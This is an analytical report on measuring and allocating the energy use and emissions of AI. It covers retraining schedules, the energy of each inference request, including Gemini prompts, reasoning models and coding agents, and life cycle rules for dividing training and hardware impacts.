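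Frequent training runs can add up quickly. Wu and colleagues report that a median production training job at Meta took 2.96 GPU-days, or 71 GPU-hours. Repeating that job weekly would take about 3,700 GPU-hours a year, and repeating it hourly would take 622,000, more than 40% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final training runs. They do not say how large the hourly search jobs were, so this calculation is only an illustration.

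No large company seems to have published a comparable breakdown of individual models since. In January 2026, Rottenberg and colleagues still took their shares for each phase of AI from the same paper's company-wide split of power capacity (10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference). The per-model results predate ChatGPT, and the only language model among them was a translation system. They are good evidence about Meta's recommendation models before 2022, but weak evidence about today's chatbots.

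### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

Retraining a model on a schedule may waste energy if the model has not become less accurate. An alternative is to monitor the model or its data and retrain only when something changes.

Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured the energy used by both approaches for models that predict failures in data centres. They used hard drive records from the storage company Backblaze and computing job records from Alibaba and Google. Half of each data set trained the first model, and the rest arrived in monthly, weekly or daily batches. On the fixed schedule, the team retrained after every batch. Under the other approach, it retrained only when a statistical test found that the new data differed from the training data. The trigger was a change in the data rather than a fall in accuracy, which can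 take a lot of work to monitor because engineers first have to establish the right answers.

| Data and schedule | Fixed schedule | Best trigger | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze, monthly for 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba, weekly for 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 44% |
| Google, daily for 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 8% |

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues round the savings to about 7%, 40% and 10%. These figures include the energy used by the test, which was always below 4% of the total, and the triggers in the table did not reduce accuracy. But the team tried three versions of the test, and the table shows only the best one for each data set. An operator could not have known in advance which version that would be. On the Alibaba data, one version never detected the drift, so the model was not retrained and its accuracy score was at least 4% lower. On the Google data,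 two versions triggered retraining so often that they used more energy than the daily schedule, and one of them also lowered accuracy by 1%.

Training on less data saved energy more reliably. Using only the newest data instead of the full history cut the energy used for scheduled retraining by up to 25%. Accuracy stayed the same for Backblaze, rose by 1% for Alibaba and fell by at most 1.5% for Google.

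The largest estimate for a whole year, 11.1 megajoules for the Google model, is only about 3 kWh. These were simple models on a desktop machine, and the percentages may not carry over to large neural networks. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues attribute the differences between the data sets to retraining frequency, but that explains only part of them. The Google model used about 880 times as much energy a year as the Backblaze model. Retraining daily instead of monthly accounts for a factor of 30, and the remaining factor of about 30 comes from the higher energy use of each run.

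In *HarmonE*, Bhatt, Biswas and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger that does respond to falling accuracy. Their system predicts road traffic from a Californian highway sensor and combines accuracy and energy use into one score. It acts when the running average of the score drops too low, when energy use gets too high or when the data drifts. In tests, the system maintained its accuracy and met its sustainability goals, including using less energy. However, besides retraining less often, it can also save energy by switching to a lighter model for inference or bringing back an earlier version instead of retraining. The result therefore supports managing retraining and inference together, but does not show how much energy a trigger saves by itself.

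Dasari's simulations give reasons to doubt that triggered retraining is better than scheduled retraining in general. They compared three policies on a stream of 10,000 artificial observations. One retrained at regular intervals, one when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one when a statistical detector called ADWIN found a change in the errors. Each policy was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table gives average accuracy after the data began to change.

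| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule outperformed the triggers by 8.6 to 16 percentage points when the data changed suddenly or gradually. The triggers did slightly better when the data kept switching back and forth, but that difference was not statistically significant. The error threshold tended to react to random noise and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the real change came. ADWIN retrained too little, using only about 30% of its allowed retrainings during gradual change.

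Dasari counted retrainings and did not measure energy. If every retraining used the same amount of energy, ADWIN would have used well under half as much as the schedule during gradual change, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. When the model also learned a little from every observation, the choice of policy made little difference, and even a model with no full retraining did as well as the rest. Those small updates also use energy, which a count of retrainings leaves out. The experiments also used a simple linear model that received the right answer immediately after each prediction, which many real systems do not.

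A simpler option is to retrain on a fixed schedule, but less often. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten kinds of model on sales data for tens of thousands of retail products, with policies ranging from continuous retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and lowered computing costs. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), estimates that costs could fall by up to 75%. Retail demand has regular patterns that a model can learn once, so the result may not hold for fraud detection or news recommendations. Still, it suggests that some companies retrain far more often than accuracy requires.

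### What operators would need to record

Retrainings should be counted from job logs, because a schedule can be misleading. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but each update took 520 steps to train and deploy. The system could not start a new update before the last one finished, so it skipped half of the scheduled updates.

Energy per run is best measured directly, and Boavizta recommends CodeCarbon, a free program that records the energy use of a training job. Data volume helps explain why one update uses more energy than another, but it cannot replace the measurement. The larger Apertus 1.5 model processed 713 tokens per second on each GPU in the first stage of continued pretraining and 119 when training on the longest texts, so each token took about six times as much chip time. Online training has no separate runs to count, so the operator needs to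 measure the energy used per day, separately from inference if both happen on the same machines.

Customer fine-tuning jobs need to be counted separately, along with the energy each one uses. A provider can log the jobs run on its own servers, but it has no record of fine-tuning done after someone downloads the model's parameters. That energy will appear, if anywhere, in the accounts of the customer or a cloud company.

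Few organisations publish any of this, partly because the usual methods do not require it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls training "episodic" and divides the operation of AI into training and inference only. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous retraining among the stages that modern AI has added, but its formula for the cost of using a model has terms for experimentation, training, hardware and inference, and none for retraining. An analyst could count every update as training, but would have to know how many updates the model will receive over its life.

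The software that automates retraining could supply the figures, since it starts the jobs. But according to *Harmonica* (2026), a paper on more sustainable versions of such software, sustainability is a side effect of most of these tools rather than a design requirement. Companies then merge any records that do exist into broader categories in their accounts. A scheduled refresh may be counted as research and development compute because it is training, or as a cost of running a product because it keeps the product working. Either way, the accounts would not show a separate figure for retraining.

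## Deployment inference: energy per use multiplied by use

Serving users doesn't come in separate runs that an operator can log one by one. A large service answers many requests at once on the same machines, so the energy of any single request has to be calculated. The total is a sum over the types of request:

deployment inference energy = sum over request types of (energy per request × number of requests) + energy of capacity kept ready but idle

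Suppose a service gives 100 million short answers a day at 0.3 Wh each and writes 2 million research reports at 10 Wh each. The answers use 30 MWh and the reports 20 MWh, so 2% of the requests take 40% of the energy. If spare servers use another 5 MWh, the day's total is 55 MWh.

Operators keep spare servers switched on to cover traffic peaks and machine failures. A server that draws 7 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle uses 118 kWh in a day with 14 busy hours, 17% of it while idle. With only seven busy hours, the idle share rises to 41%. Some published per-request figures already include idle energy, and adding the second term to those figures would count that energy twice. Energy that the same servers use for training overnight, or for generating answers during reinforcement learning, doesn't count as deployment inference.

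### What sets the energy of a request

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill) and then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). In ordinary chat, decoding takes most of the energy. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a study from Microsoft, estimate the energy of a request from the time a server spends on its output:

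energy per request = server power × (output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × PUE

Suppose a server with eight H100 chips draws 7.1 kW and produces 2,000 tokens per second for all its users combined. Each token takes 3.55 joules, so a 300-token answer takes 0.30 Wh (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules), or 0.36 Wh at a PUE of 1.2.

Batching, or serving many requests together, has a large effect on this result. At each decoding step, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models on seven tasks and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. However, larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next word.

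Larger models generally use more energy per token, but many recent ones activate only some of their parameters for each token. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, a 32-billion-parameter model that activates all its parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a 30-billion-parameter model that activates 3 billion. A third Qwen model, which activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model because it needs several chips to hold all its parameters.

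Reasoning models write out "thinking" tokens before they answer, often without showing them to the user. Chung and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning off for conversation and on for problem solving:

| Qwen 3 32B on one Nvidia B200 | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
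| GPU energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| GPU energy per answer | 95 J (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoning answers had 11 times as many tokens as the chat answers, and each token took about twice the energy, so each answer used 23 times as much energy. The energy per token rose because the chip stores intermediate results for every token of every request it is handling. Long answers fill its memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. Multiplying the chat figure by 11 to account only for the longer answers would give about half the true value.

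At equal response speed, the newer B200 GPU used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models. The median saving was 35%, though results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. Storing numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 reduced energy use by a median of 11% in large batches but increased it by 30% in very small ones.

### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

The most detailed figure from a provider is Google's. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts. They matched each model's jobs to machines, metered the machines' power supplies and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh.

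| Item | Full boundary | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | not counted |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | not counted |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |

The narrow boundary imitates a typical laboratory benchmark. It covers only the chips in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Limiting it to those data centres lowers the chips' figure from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh.

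Even the full boundary excludes networks outside the data centre, users' devices, data storage and training. Adding a share of training to each prompt would require a rule for spreading a one-time impact over future use, which Elsworth and colleagues leave to later work. Their water figure of 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, covers cooling at the data centre. In *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, Mukherjee (2026) reports researchers' objection that the amount is far higher when it includes water used by power plants.

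The emissions figure of 0.03 grams is market-based, meaning it counts Google's clean power purchases, which lower the carbon intensity of its electricity from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the location-based intensity of 345 grams, the figure for the same prompt would be about 0.09 grams, including 0.01 grams for making the hardware.

Calculating total energy from the number of prompts requires the average energy per prompt, but Google's figure is a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of very demanding prompts would pull the average up. Oviedo and colleagues' simulation suggests how large the error could be. Their median query uses 0.31 Wh, while a billion queries use 0.73 GWh, which includes a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. Without that factor, the average query uses 0.56 Wh, 1.8 times the median. When 10% of the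 queries are long, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the total rises to 1.7 GWh and the long queries use about 60% of it.

Google's method of calculating the median also affects its best-known claim, that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in one year. The company ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the 50th-percentile prompt and reports that model's average. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 2 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the median falls by 90% and the average across all prompts falls by 3%.

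Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of machines. They don't publish the average or the mix of models, so nobody outside Google can tell how much energy per prompt fell across the whole service. The measurement is good evidence that an ordinary Gemini text prompt used little energy in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about the service as a whole. Google has also changed its models since then.

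### Metering, benchmarks and outside models

This kind of metering captures actual traffic, batch sizes and idle time, but only the provider can do it, and the provider decides what to publish. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how the figure was obtained or what it covered.

Researchers can run open models on their own hardware, where they control the model, the task and the batch size, and anyone with the same chips can check the result. But the results represent commercial use only if the setup resembles a commercial service. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B. The AI Energy Score project, which runs one request at a time, measured 1.72 Wh per query, and the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which batches requests, measured 0.04 Wh.

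The 2026 study by Chung's team, which runs ML.ENERGY, uses the same approach. It measures only GPU energy, once the server has reached a steady full load. With each model in its most efficient configuration on the B200, conversation used an average of 184 joules, or 0.05 Wh. Multiplying by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its chip figure, gives about 0.09 Wh. That is well below Google's 0.24 Wh, as expected for smaller models on newer chips with no idle time. The figure is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much energy a service uses.

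For closed models, outsiders have to guess the model's size and how the provider serves it. Oviedo and colleagues used published speeds of large open models as stand-ins and estimated 0.31 Wh for a typical query, close to both companies' figures. They had those figures to compare against, so the agreement is not a blind test. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches each closed model to open ones that perform similarly and projects its energy use from measurements of those. It adds idle capacity, cooling and the impact of making the hardware. The dashboard assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its comparison leaves out the extra energy used by models that write longer answers. Anyone estimating a total would need to use actual token counts.

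### From chat answers to agents

Per-request energy figures differ in method and in which parts of the system they cover. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and recorded what each one covers. Of the 132 that give an energy value, 127 include the AI chips and 112 include the rest of the server, but only one, Google's, fully includes idle capacity. Bahi then adjusted the estimates so that they all cover the server plus data-centre overhead, multiplying chip-only figures by 1.72 and server figures without overhead by 1.13. The 1.72 is a little too high because it is based on Google's 0.24 Wh, which includes idle machines, but it applies to only three estimates.

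Bahi attributes most of the disagreement between published figures to differences in boundary and task. The database supports the task explanation better than the boundary one. The conversion left 110 of the 132 values unchanged, and afterwards the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. Small open models and an outdated estimate from 2023 account for the extremes. The five estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or a comparable large service range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

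Between tasks, the differences are far larger:

| Task | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |

These values are not equally reliable. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one modelling study, and the agent value comes from one person's records.

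An agent is a program in which a model plans a job, runs tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. It may call the model dozens of times for one instruction. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote 0.4% of those tokens. About 96% were cached tokens, which are earlier parts of the conversation that the agent sends again with every call.

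The provider stores its intermediate results for cached tokens, so the model doesn't have to reprocess those tokens, but it still has to read the stored results for each new token it writes. No provider has published how much energy this takes. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of a fresh input token, in line with Anthropic's price discount, and varied that share from 1% to 25%. The result was about 170 kWh in total, or 150 Wh per prompt. TokWatt's agent value comes from this estimate.

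Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, show how much an energy estimate depends on its assumptions. They recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, totalling 752 tasks and 993 million tokens, and estimated its energy use with two methods. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator, bases chip energy on output tokens alone, while their own method adds the energy of reading the cache. A third estimate could be made with the factors in Couch (2026), *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, which TokWatt also lists. They put a million output tokens at 1,950 Wh, the same number of fresh input tokens at a fifth of that (390 Wh) and cached ones at a fiftieth (39 Wh).

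| Method | Energy for the ten weeks | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 10 kWh | 13 Wh |
| Couch's factors | 63 kWh | 83 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 248 kWh | 330 Wh |

The lowest figure is hard to defend because it leaves out 95% of the tokens. The highest may be too high. About 90% of its energy comes from reading the cache, but the model behind that estimate was calibrated on requests of 500 tokens, and a typical request in the engineer's records had a context of more than 150,000. Vartziotis and colleagues place their result at or towards the upper end of the plausible range. The middle figure uses a ratio taken from a price list. The energy used by an agent's task will remain uncertain by a factor of ten or more until a provider meters this kind of work.

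Energy use also depends on how people use agents. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new conversation for each task would have saved up to 60% of the energy, because the agent would have carried less history from one task to the next. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes need to recover information it had lost. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured energy use on software tasks and found that it generally rose with the complexity of the set-up, from a direct question to a team of four agents.

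A model that uses less energy per token can use more energy per task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested models compressed to 4-bit numbers. The compressed models generally used less energy per token, but some needed so many extra tokens that they used up to 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. Which of two models looks more efficient can therefore depend on the functional unit, the unit of service to which an analyst assigns the energy, such as a token or a completed task.

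### Why volume is harder to pin down

The energy per request for ordinary chat is now known to within a factor of about two. The number of requests is less well known, partly because it isn't clear what to count. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, and Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion queries a day for July 2025. Such figures are out of date within months, and they count a one-line question, a request for a long report and a prompt to an agent equally.

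Tokens are a better unit only if their type is known. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production*, a 2026 position paper, puts China's use at about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, roughly a thousand times the level of early 2024. If these were all output tokens, they would use 100 TWh a year by Couch's factors. If they were mixed in the same proportions as in the engineer's Claude Code records, they would use about 3 TWh. Neither figure is a serious estimate for China, where services, models and chips all differ, but the assumed mix of tokens changes the result by a factor of 30.

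Usage logs can also overcount or undercount tokens. Claude Code writes several log lines for one response and repeats the token counts on each, so adding up the lines inflated Hausfather's total by a factor of 2.2. Vartziotis and colleagues found that when an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the main log records only the second agent's last call, and so only a tenth of its tokens. Correcting this raised their energy estimate by just 5%, because the second agents did little of the work and mostly ran on a small model. The correction could be much larger in a workflow built around teams of agents.

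AI features inside other products make further requests that no public count includes. A search engine may write a summary above its results, and an office program may summarise an email before anyone asks. The companies know how often this happens but seldom publish it, and TokWatt lists AI search answers as a task but cannot give them a value. Oviedo and colleagues put web searches at around 10 billion a day. If a fifth of them produced a newly generated answer, that would add 2 billion requests a day, nearly as many as ChatGPT received in mid-2025.

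Electricity used by models running on phones and laptops is part of AI's footprint, but the IEA's total covers only data centres. Adding this electricity to the other components would make them sum to more than that total. It could matter more in future as people run agents at home. *AgentStop* (2026), which studies coding agents on consumer devices, notes that local machines remain much less efficient than the cloud. Moving a request from a data centre to a laptop may therefore increase the energy it uses while removing it from the data-centre total.

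Even the owner of a machine has difficulty measuring the energy AI uses on it. *The Energy Blind Spot* (Panigrahy and Tyagi, 2026) examines a desktop computer built on Nvidia's GB10, a chip that several manufacturers sell for running agents locally. Users can read the power of its graphics processor, but there is no supported way to read the energy of its central processor, where an agent's tools run. The paper cites a study in which the central processor used up to 44% of the energy an agent's activity added. An estimate based on tokens would leave out this energy, whether the tools ran on a desktop or on a cloud server.

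### A worked total

Two assumptions about volume and two about the mix of requests are enough to show how these uncertainties combine. The lower volume is 3 billion requests a day, slightly more than ChatGPT's in July 2025. The higher is 10 billion, about the number of web searches. In the light mix, 95% of requests are short chat answers and 5% are reasoning answers. In the heavy mix, 80% are chat, 18% are reasoning and 2% are tasks for a coding agent. With the TokWatt reference values, the average request takes:

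light mix: 0.95 × 0.34 + 0.05 × 4.7 = 0.56 Wh

heavy mix: 0.80 × 0.34 + 0.18 × 4.7 + 0.02 × 150 = 4.12 Wh

Those values mostly leave out idle capacity, so the annual totals below include the factor of 1.31 from Oviedo and colleagues. Google's figure for idle machines would add only about 10%.

| | Light mix | Heavy mix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion requests a day | 0.8 TWh a year | 5.9 TWh a year |
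| 10 billion requests a day | 2.7 TWh a year | 19.7 TWh a year |

The high case uses 25 times as much energy as the low case. Higher volume accounts for a factor of 3.3 and the heavier mix of requests for a factor of 7.4, nearly all of it from agents and reasoning. In the heavy mix, agents handle 2% of requests but use 73% of the energy. The high case assumes 150 Wh per agent task. With the same usage, its total would be 11 TWh at the low end of TokWatt's range (60 Wh per task) and 33 TWh at the high end (290 Wh).

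Heavier use of agents would soon push energy use above the levels in these cases. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for 20 chat answers and gave agents ten tasks every day, this would use 550 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Even the high case of 19.7 TWh is only about 13% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The other 87% cannot all be assigned to training, because the calculation leaves out images, video, search summaries, recommendation systems and everything businesses run automatically. A bottom-up sum like this gives a minimum for the uses it lists. The missing uses are too large and too poorly documented to estimate the energy of training, or of anything else, by subtraction.

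### The data an estimate needs

An operator could replace most of these assumptions with its own records. For each model and type of task, it would need separate token counts for output, fresh input and cached input. It would also need to link an agent's calls to the job that started them. Images and videos would need separate counts, with the resolution of each and the length of each video. The records should also include requests from features that run automatically.

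A figure for energy per token has to state which equipment it covers, because Google's chip-only and full-service figures for the same prompt differ by a factor of 2.4. It also has to reflect the service's actual load. The 2026 position paper gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for utilisation, meaning the share of a serving system's potential output that it delivers in practice. If power stayed the same, a token would take more than twice as much energy at 0.3 as at 0.7. Averages for each type of request are more useful than a single median, because total energy is the average multiplied by the number of requests.

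The emissions from a given amount of energy depend on where the servers are. For the engineer's ten weeks of coding, Vartziotis and colleagues' central estimate ranges from 9.7 kg of greenhouse gas on Sweden's grid to 147 kg on Poland's. They used the American average, which gives 96 kg, because the logs don't record where the servers were.

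## Assigning shared and one-time impacts

Working out how much of a developer's footprint belongs to one prompt requires a rule for dividing shared and one-time impacts, and different reasonable rules give different results. Even perfect records of every computing job wouldn't remove the need for a rule, because training happens once but supports billions of prompts, and the same servers may train a model in spring and answer users in autumn.

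Life cycle assessment, the standard method for this kind of account, adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 set out the procedure. The analyst begins by choosing a functional unit, such as one answered prompt, and a system boundary.

Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose a set of trained models as the unit, and a user might choose a batch of answered queries. With the developer's unit, training makes up most of the footprint, and customers' queries may not be counted. If the unit is a batch of queries, the earlier impact of training has to be spread over them. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) includes the volume of use in its unit, which is a translation system that serves a given number of requests over one year at a given quality. This is more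 informative because training's share of the footprint depends heavily on the number of requests.

### The cost of one use

For the impact of a single use, Fernandez and colleagues add three terms:

impact per use = impact of the inference itself + (hardware time × manufacturing impact ÷ hardware lifespan) + (experimentation + training) ÷ total lifetime uses

If a 300-token answer uses 0.36 Wh, including cooling, on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the inference itself causes 0.144 grams of emissions.

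The hardware term depends on the server's manufacturing impact. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) puts the emissions from making and transporting a server with eight H100 chips at 3,972 kg, and assumes that the server lasts five years and is busy 75% of the time. That gives 32,850 busy hours at 121 grams each. A server producing 2,000 tokens per second takes 0.15 seconds to generate the answer, so the answer's share is 0.005 grams.

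If building the model caused as many emissions as building Olmo 3 (4,251 tonnes), and the model answers 10 billion prompts before its developer retires it, the training term is 0.43 grams per answer. That brings the total to about 0.57 grams per answer, three-quarters of it from building the model. With 100 billion prompts, the training term falls to 0.04 grams, or about 22% of the total.

The lifespan should count only the hours when the machine is busy. Dividing by all 43,800 hours in five years would leave a quarter of the manufacturing impact unassigned to any task. To avoid this, Attieh and colleagues use a version of the formula that multiplies the lifespan by the fraction of time the machine is active.

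### When inference overtakes training

Cumulative inference equals the one-time cost when:

number of uses = one-time energy ÷ energy per use

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt and the Allen Institute's energy totals for Olmo 3 can illustrate the calculation, although they come from different systems and Gemini presumably took far more energy to build. Olmo 3's final runs used 1.95 GWh, as much energy as about 8 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh each. All the computing for the project, including experiments and data generation, used 12.3 GWh, equal to about 51 billion prompts.

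| Lifetime prompts | Final runs only, per prompt | All development and training, per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.95 Wh | 12.3 Wh |
| 10 billion | 0.195 Wh | 1.23 Wh |
| 100 billion | 0.0195 Wh | 0.123 Wh |

At 10 billion prompts, inference has used more energy than the final training runs but only a fifth as much as the whole project. Two analysts with the same records could therefore disagree about whether training or inference has used more energy.

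A service answering 2.5 billion prompts a day would pass the first crossover in just over three days and the second in three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 0.31 TWh. At the same traffic and energy per prompt, inference would take about 17 months to use that much, and longer if experiments were counted. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) states that the main energy use has shifted from one-time training to recurring inference. For a single large model, this is true only once inference has used more energy than training, and the developer may replace the model before then.

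More efficient inference also delays the crossover. If each prompt took 0.12 Wh, the two thresholds would double to 16 billion and 102 billion.

The energy per use in this calculation must exclude training energy. Ostrovsky's figure of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot already includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so using it in the formula would count some of that energy twice.

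### Estimating lifetime use

Nobody knows in advance how much a new model will be used over its lifetime, and developers rarely publish the total afterwards. Llopis-Garcia found a disclosed serving volume for only one individual model, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI said it had served more than 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks, or about 1.9 trillion a day. At that rate, a model would serve 695 trillion tokens over an assumed 12-month life. Meta reported 8,930 tonnes of emissions for training its largest Llama 3.1 model, which would be 12.8 grams per million tokens if spread over that volume. A six-month life would double the figure to 25.7 grams, and an 18-month life would lower it to 8.6.

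This calculation combines one company's training with another company's traffic. The traffic figure is an early rate for a fast-growing coding model, and OpenAI did not say whether it counted input tokens as well as output tokens. Llopis-Garcia points out all these problems and expects the result to be too low because it leaves out experiments.

Other assumptions give very different answers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies, gives an example in which training contributes 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on the number of tokens assumed over the model's lifetime. According to Llopis-Garcia, the framework's default for training is 0.1 kg per million tokens. This default is nearly eight times the 12.8 grams above and 34 times Llopis-Garcia's value for a medium-sized model, for which training makes up only about 8% of the footprint.

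Comparing development and inference in the same year avoids the need for forecasting. Llopis-Garcia collects three estimates, in which all development and training uses 0.67, 1.5 and 2.5 times as much energy as serving users, or 40%, 60% and 71% of the combined total. None of the estimates measures the energy of a current development fleet, and two are based on spending or capacity rather than energy. The method also assigns to today's prompts the energy used to develop models that aren't out yet, which is a drawback when calculating a prompt's footprint but not when dividing an annual total.

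### Models built from other models

Lucie 7B is an open French language model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) covers only the developers' own work because unknown third parties can reuse and change the model. The calculated footprint of pretraining was 21.1 tonnes, but no one can say how many uses to divide it by. Counting downloads would not help much, because one copy may sit unused while another may serve millions of people.

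Developers who fine-tune an open model have to decide whether to count its original training. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions across many published models, finds that a few very large base models dominate the total and that fine-tuned models contribute only a minor share. Double counting a shared base, as with Olmo 3's two versions, therefore becomes a much larger error as more developers fine-tune it. Suppose 100 companies each used 1 MWh to fine-tune the same base, which took 1,515 MWh to build. If each company counted the base in full, their accounts would total 151,600 MWh, but the computing would have used only 1,615 MWh.

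Distillation raises the same problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually to make inference cheaper. Attieh and colleagues describe three ways to assign the impact of the teacher's training: count all of it toward the student, count none of it, or divide it equally among the teacher's students. If a teacher took 10 GWh to build and a company uses it to make five students at 1 GWh each, the true total is 15 GWh.

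| Teacher's energy assigned to each student | Energy per student | Sum for five students |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 GWh | 55 GWh |
| One fifth | 3 GWh | 15 GWh |
| None | 1 GWh | 5 GWh |

Assigning all of the teacher's 10 GWh to a student makes sense if the teacher exists only to produce that student. Equal shares add up to the correct total, but a sixth student would change the figures for the other five. Equal shares also assign too much to the students if the teacher serves users itself. Assigning none is reasonable if the teacher was already in use, but if the company never released the teacher, no product's total would include the 10 GWh.

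Attieh and colleagues also calculated how much a student model must translate before its savings at inference make up for the impact of distilling it. For one English–Icelandic student, the break-even point rose from 285 million output tokens at the smallest batch size they tabulate to 1.18 billion at the largest. Larger batches made the teacher more efficient too, so the student saved less on each token. A break-even point calculated for one way of serving a model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

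### Dividing the hardware

The carbon intensity of the electricity largely determines how much it matters how hardware's manufacturing emissions are divided. Lucie's developers trained it on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer whose H100 section causes 417.5 tonnes of emissions a year. Léobet and colleagues attribute 54% to electricity and 46% to manufacturing. The manufacturing share includes 18 tonnes from leaked refrigerant and diesel, which are operational emissions. Without them, the share is 42%. French electricity emitted 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 400 grams, the same machines would cause over 4,300 tonnes a year, and manufacturing would account for about 4%.

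Analysts can divide the manufacturing impact by time, energy or revenue. For example, a company might train models, run a free chatbot and sell a coding agent, all on identical servers. The share of the servers' manufacturing impact assigned to one year is 1,000 tonnes.

| | Training | Free chatbot | Paid coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-hours | 4 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| Average power | 9 kW | 5 kW | 8 kW |
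| Revenue | none | $10 million | $90 million |
| Share by time | 400 t | 400 t | 200 t |
| Share by energy | 500 t | 278 t | 222 t |
| Share by revenue | 0 t | 100 t | 900 t |

Dividing impacts by time has the best physical justification. A job that occupies a server prevents others from using it, however much power it draws, and the need for servers leads to their manufacture. Fernandez and colleagues also use time shares, but describe the choice as an open research problem. Dividing by energy is convenient when an operator already meters it. Revenue is a poor measure of machine use. Training would be assigned nothing because it has no customers, and a price cut would change the split even if every server did the same work.

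Dividing a shared computer's footprint among projects requires a rule for idle time. Jean Zay's H100 chips could supply 12.75 million GPU-hours a year, and researchers use roughly 11.39 million. Léobet and colleagues divide the footprint by the hours used, which gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour and spreads the footprint of idle time over all projects. Dividing by the full capacity would leave about 45 tonnes a year unassigned.

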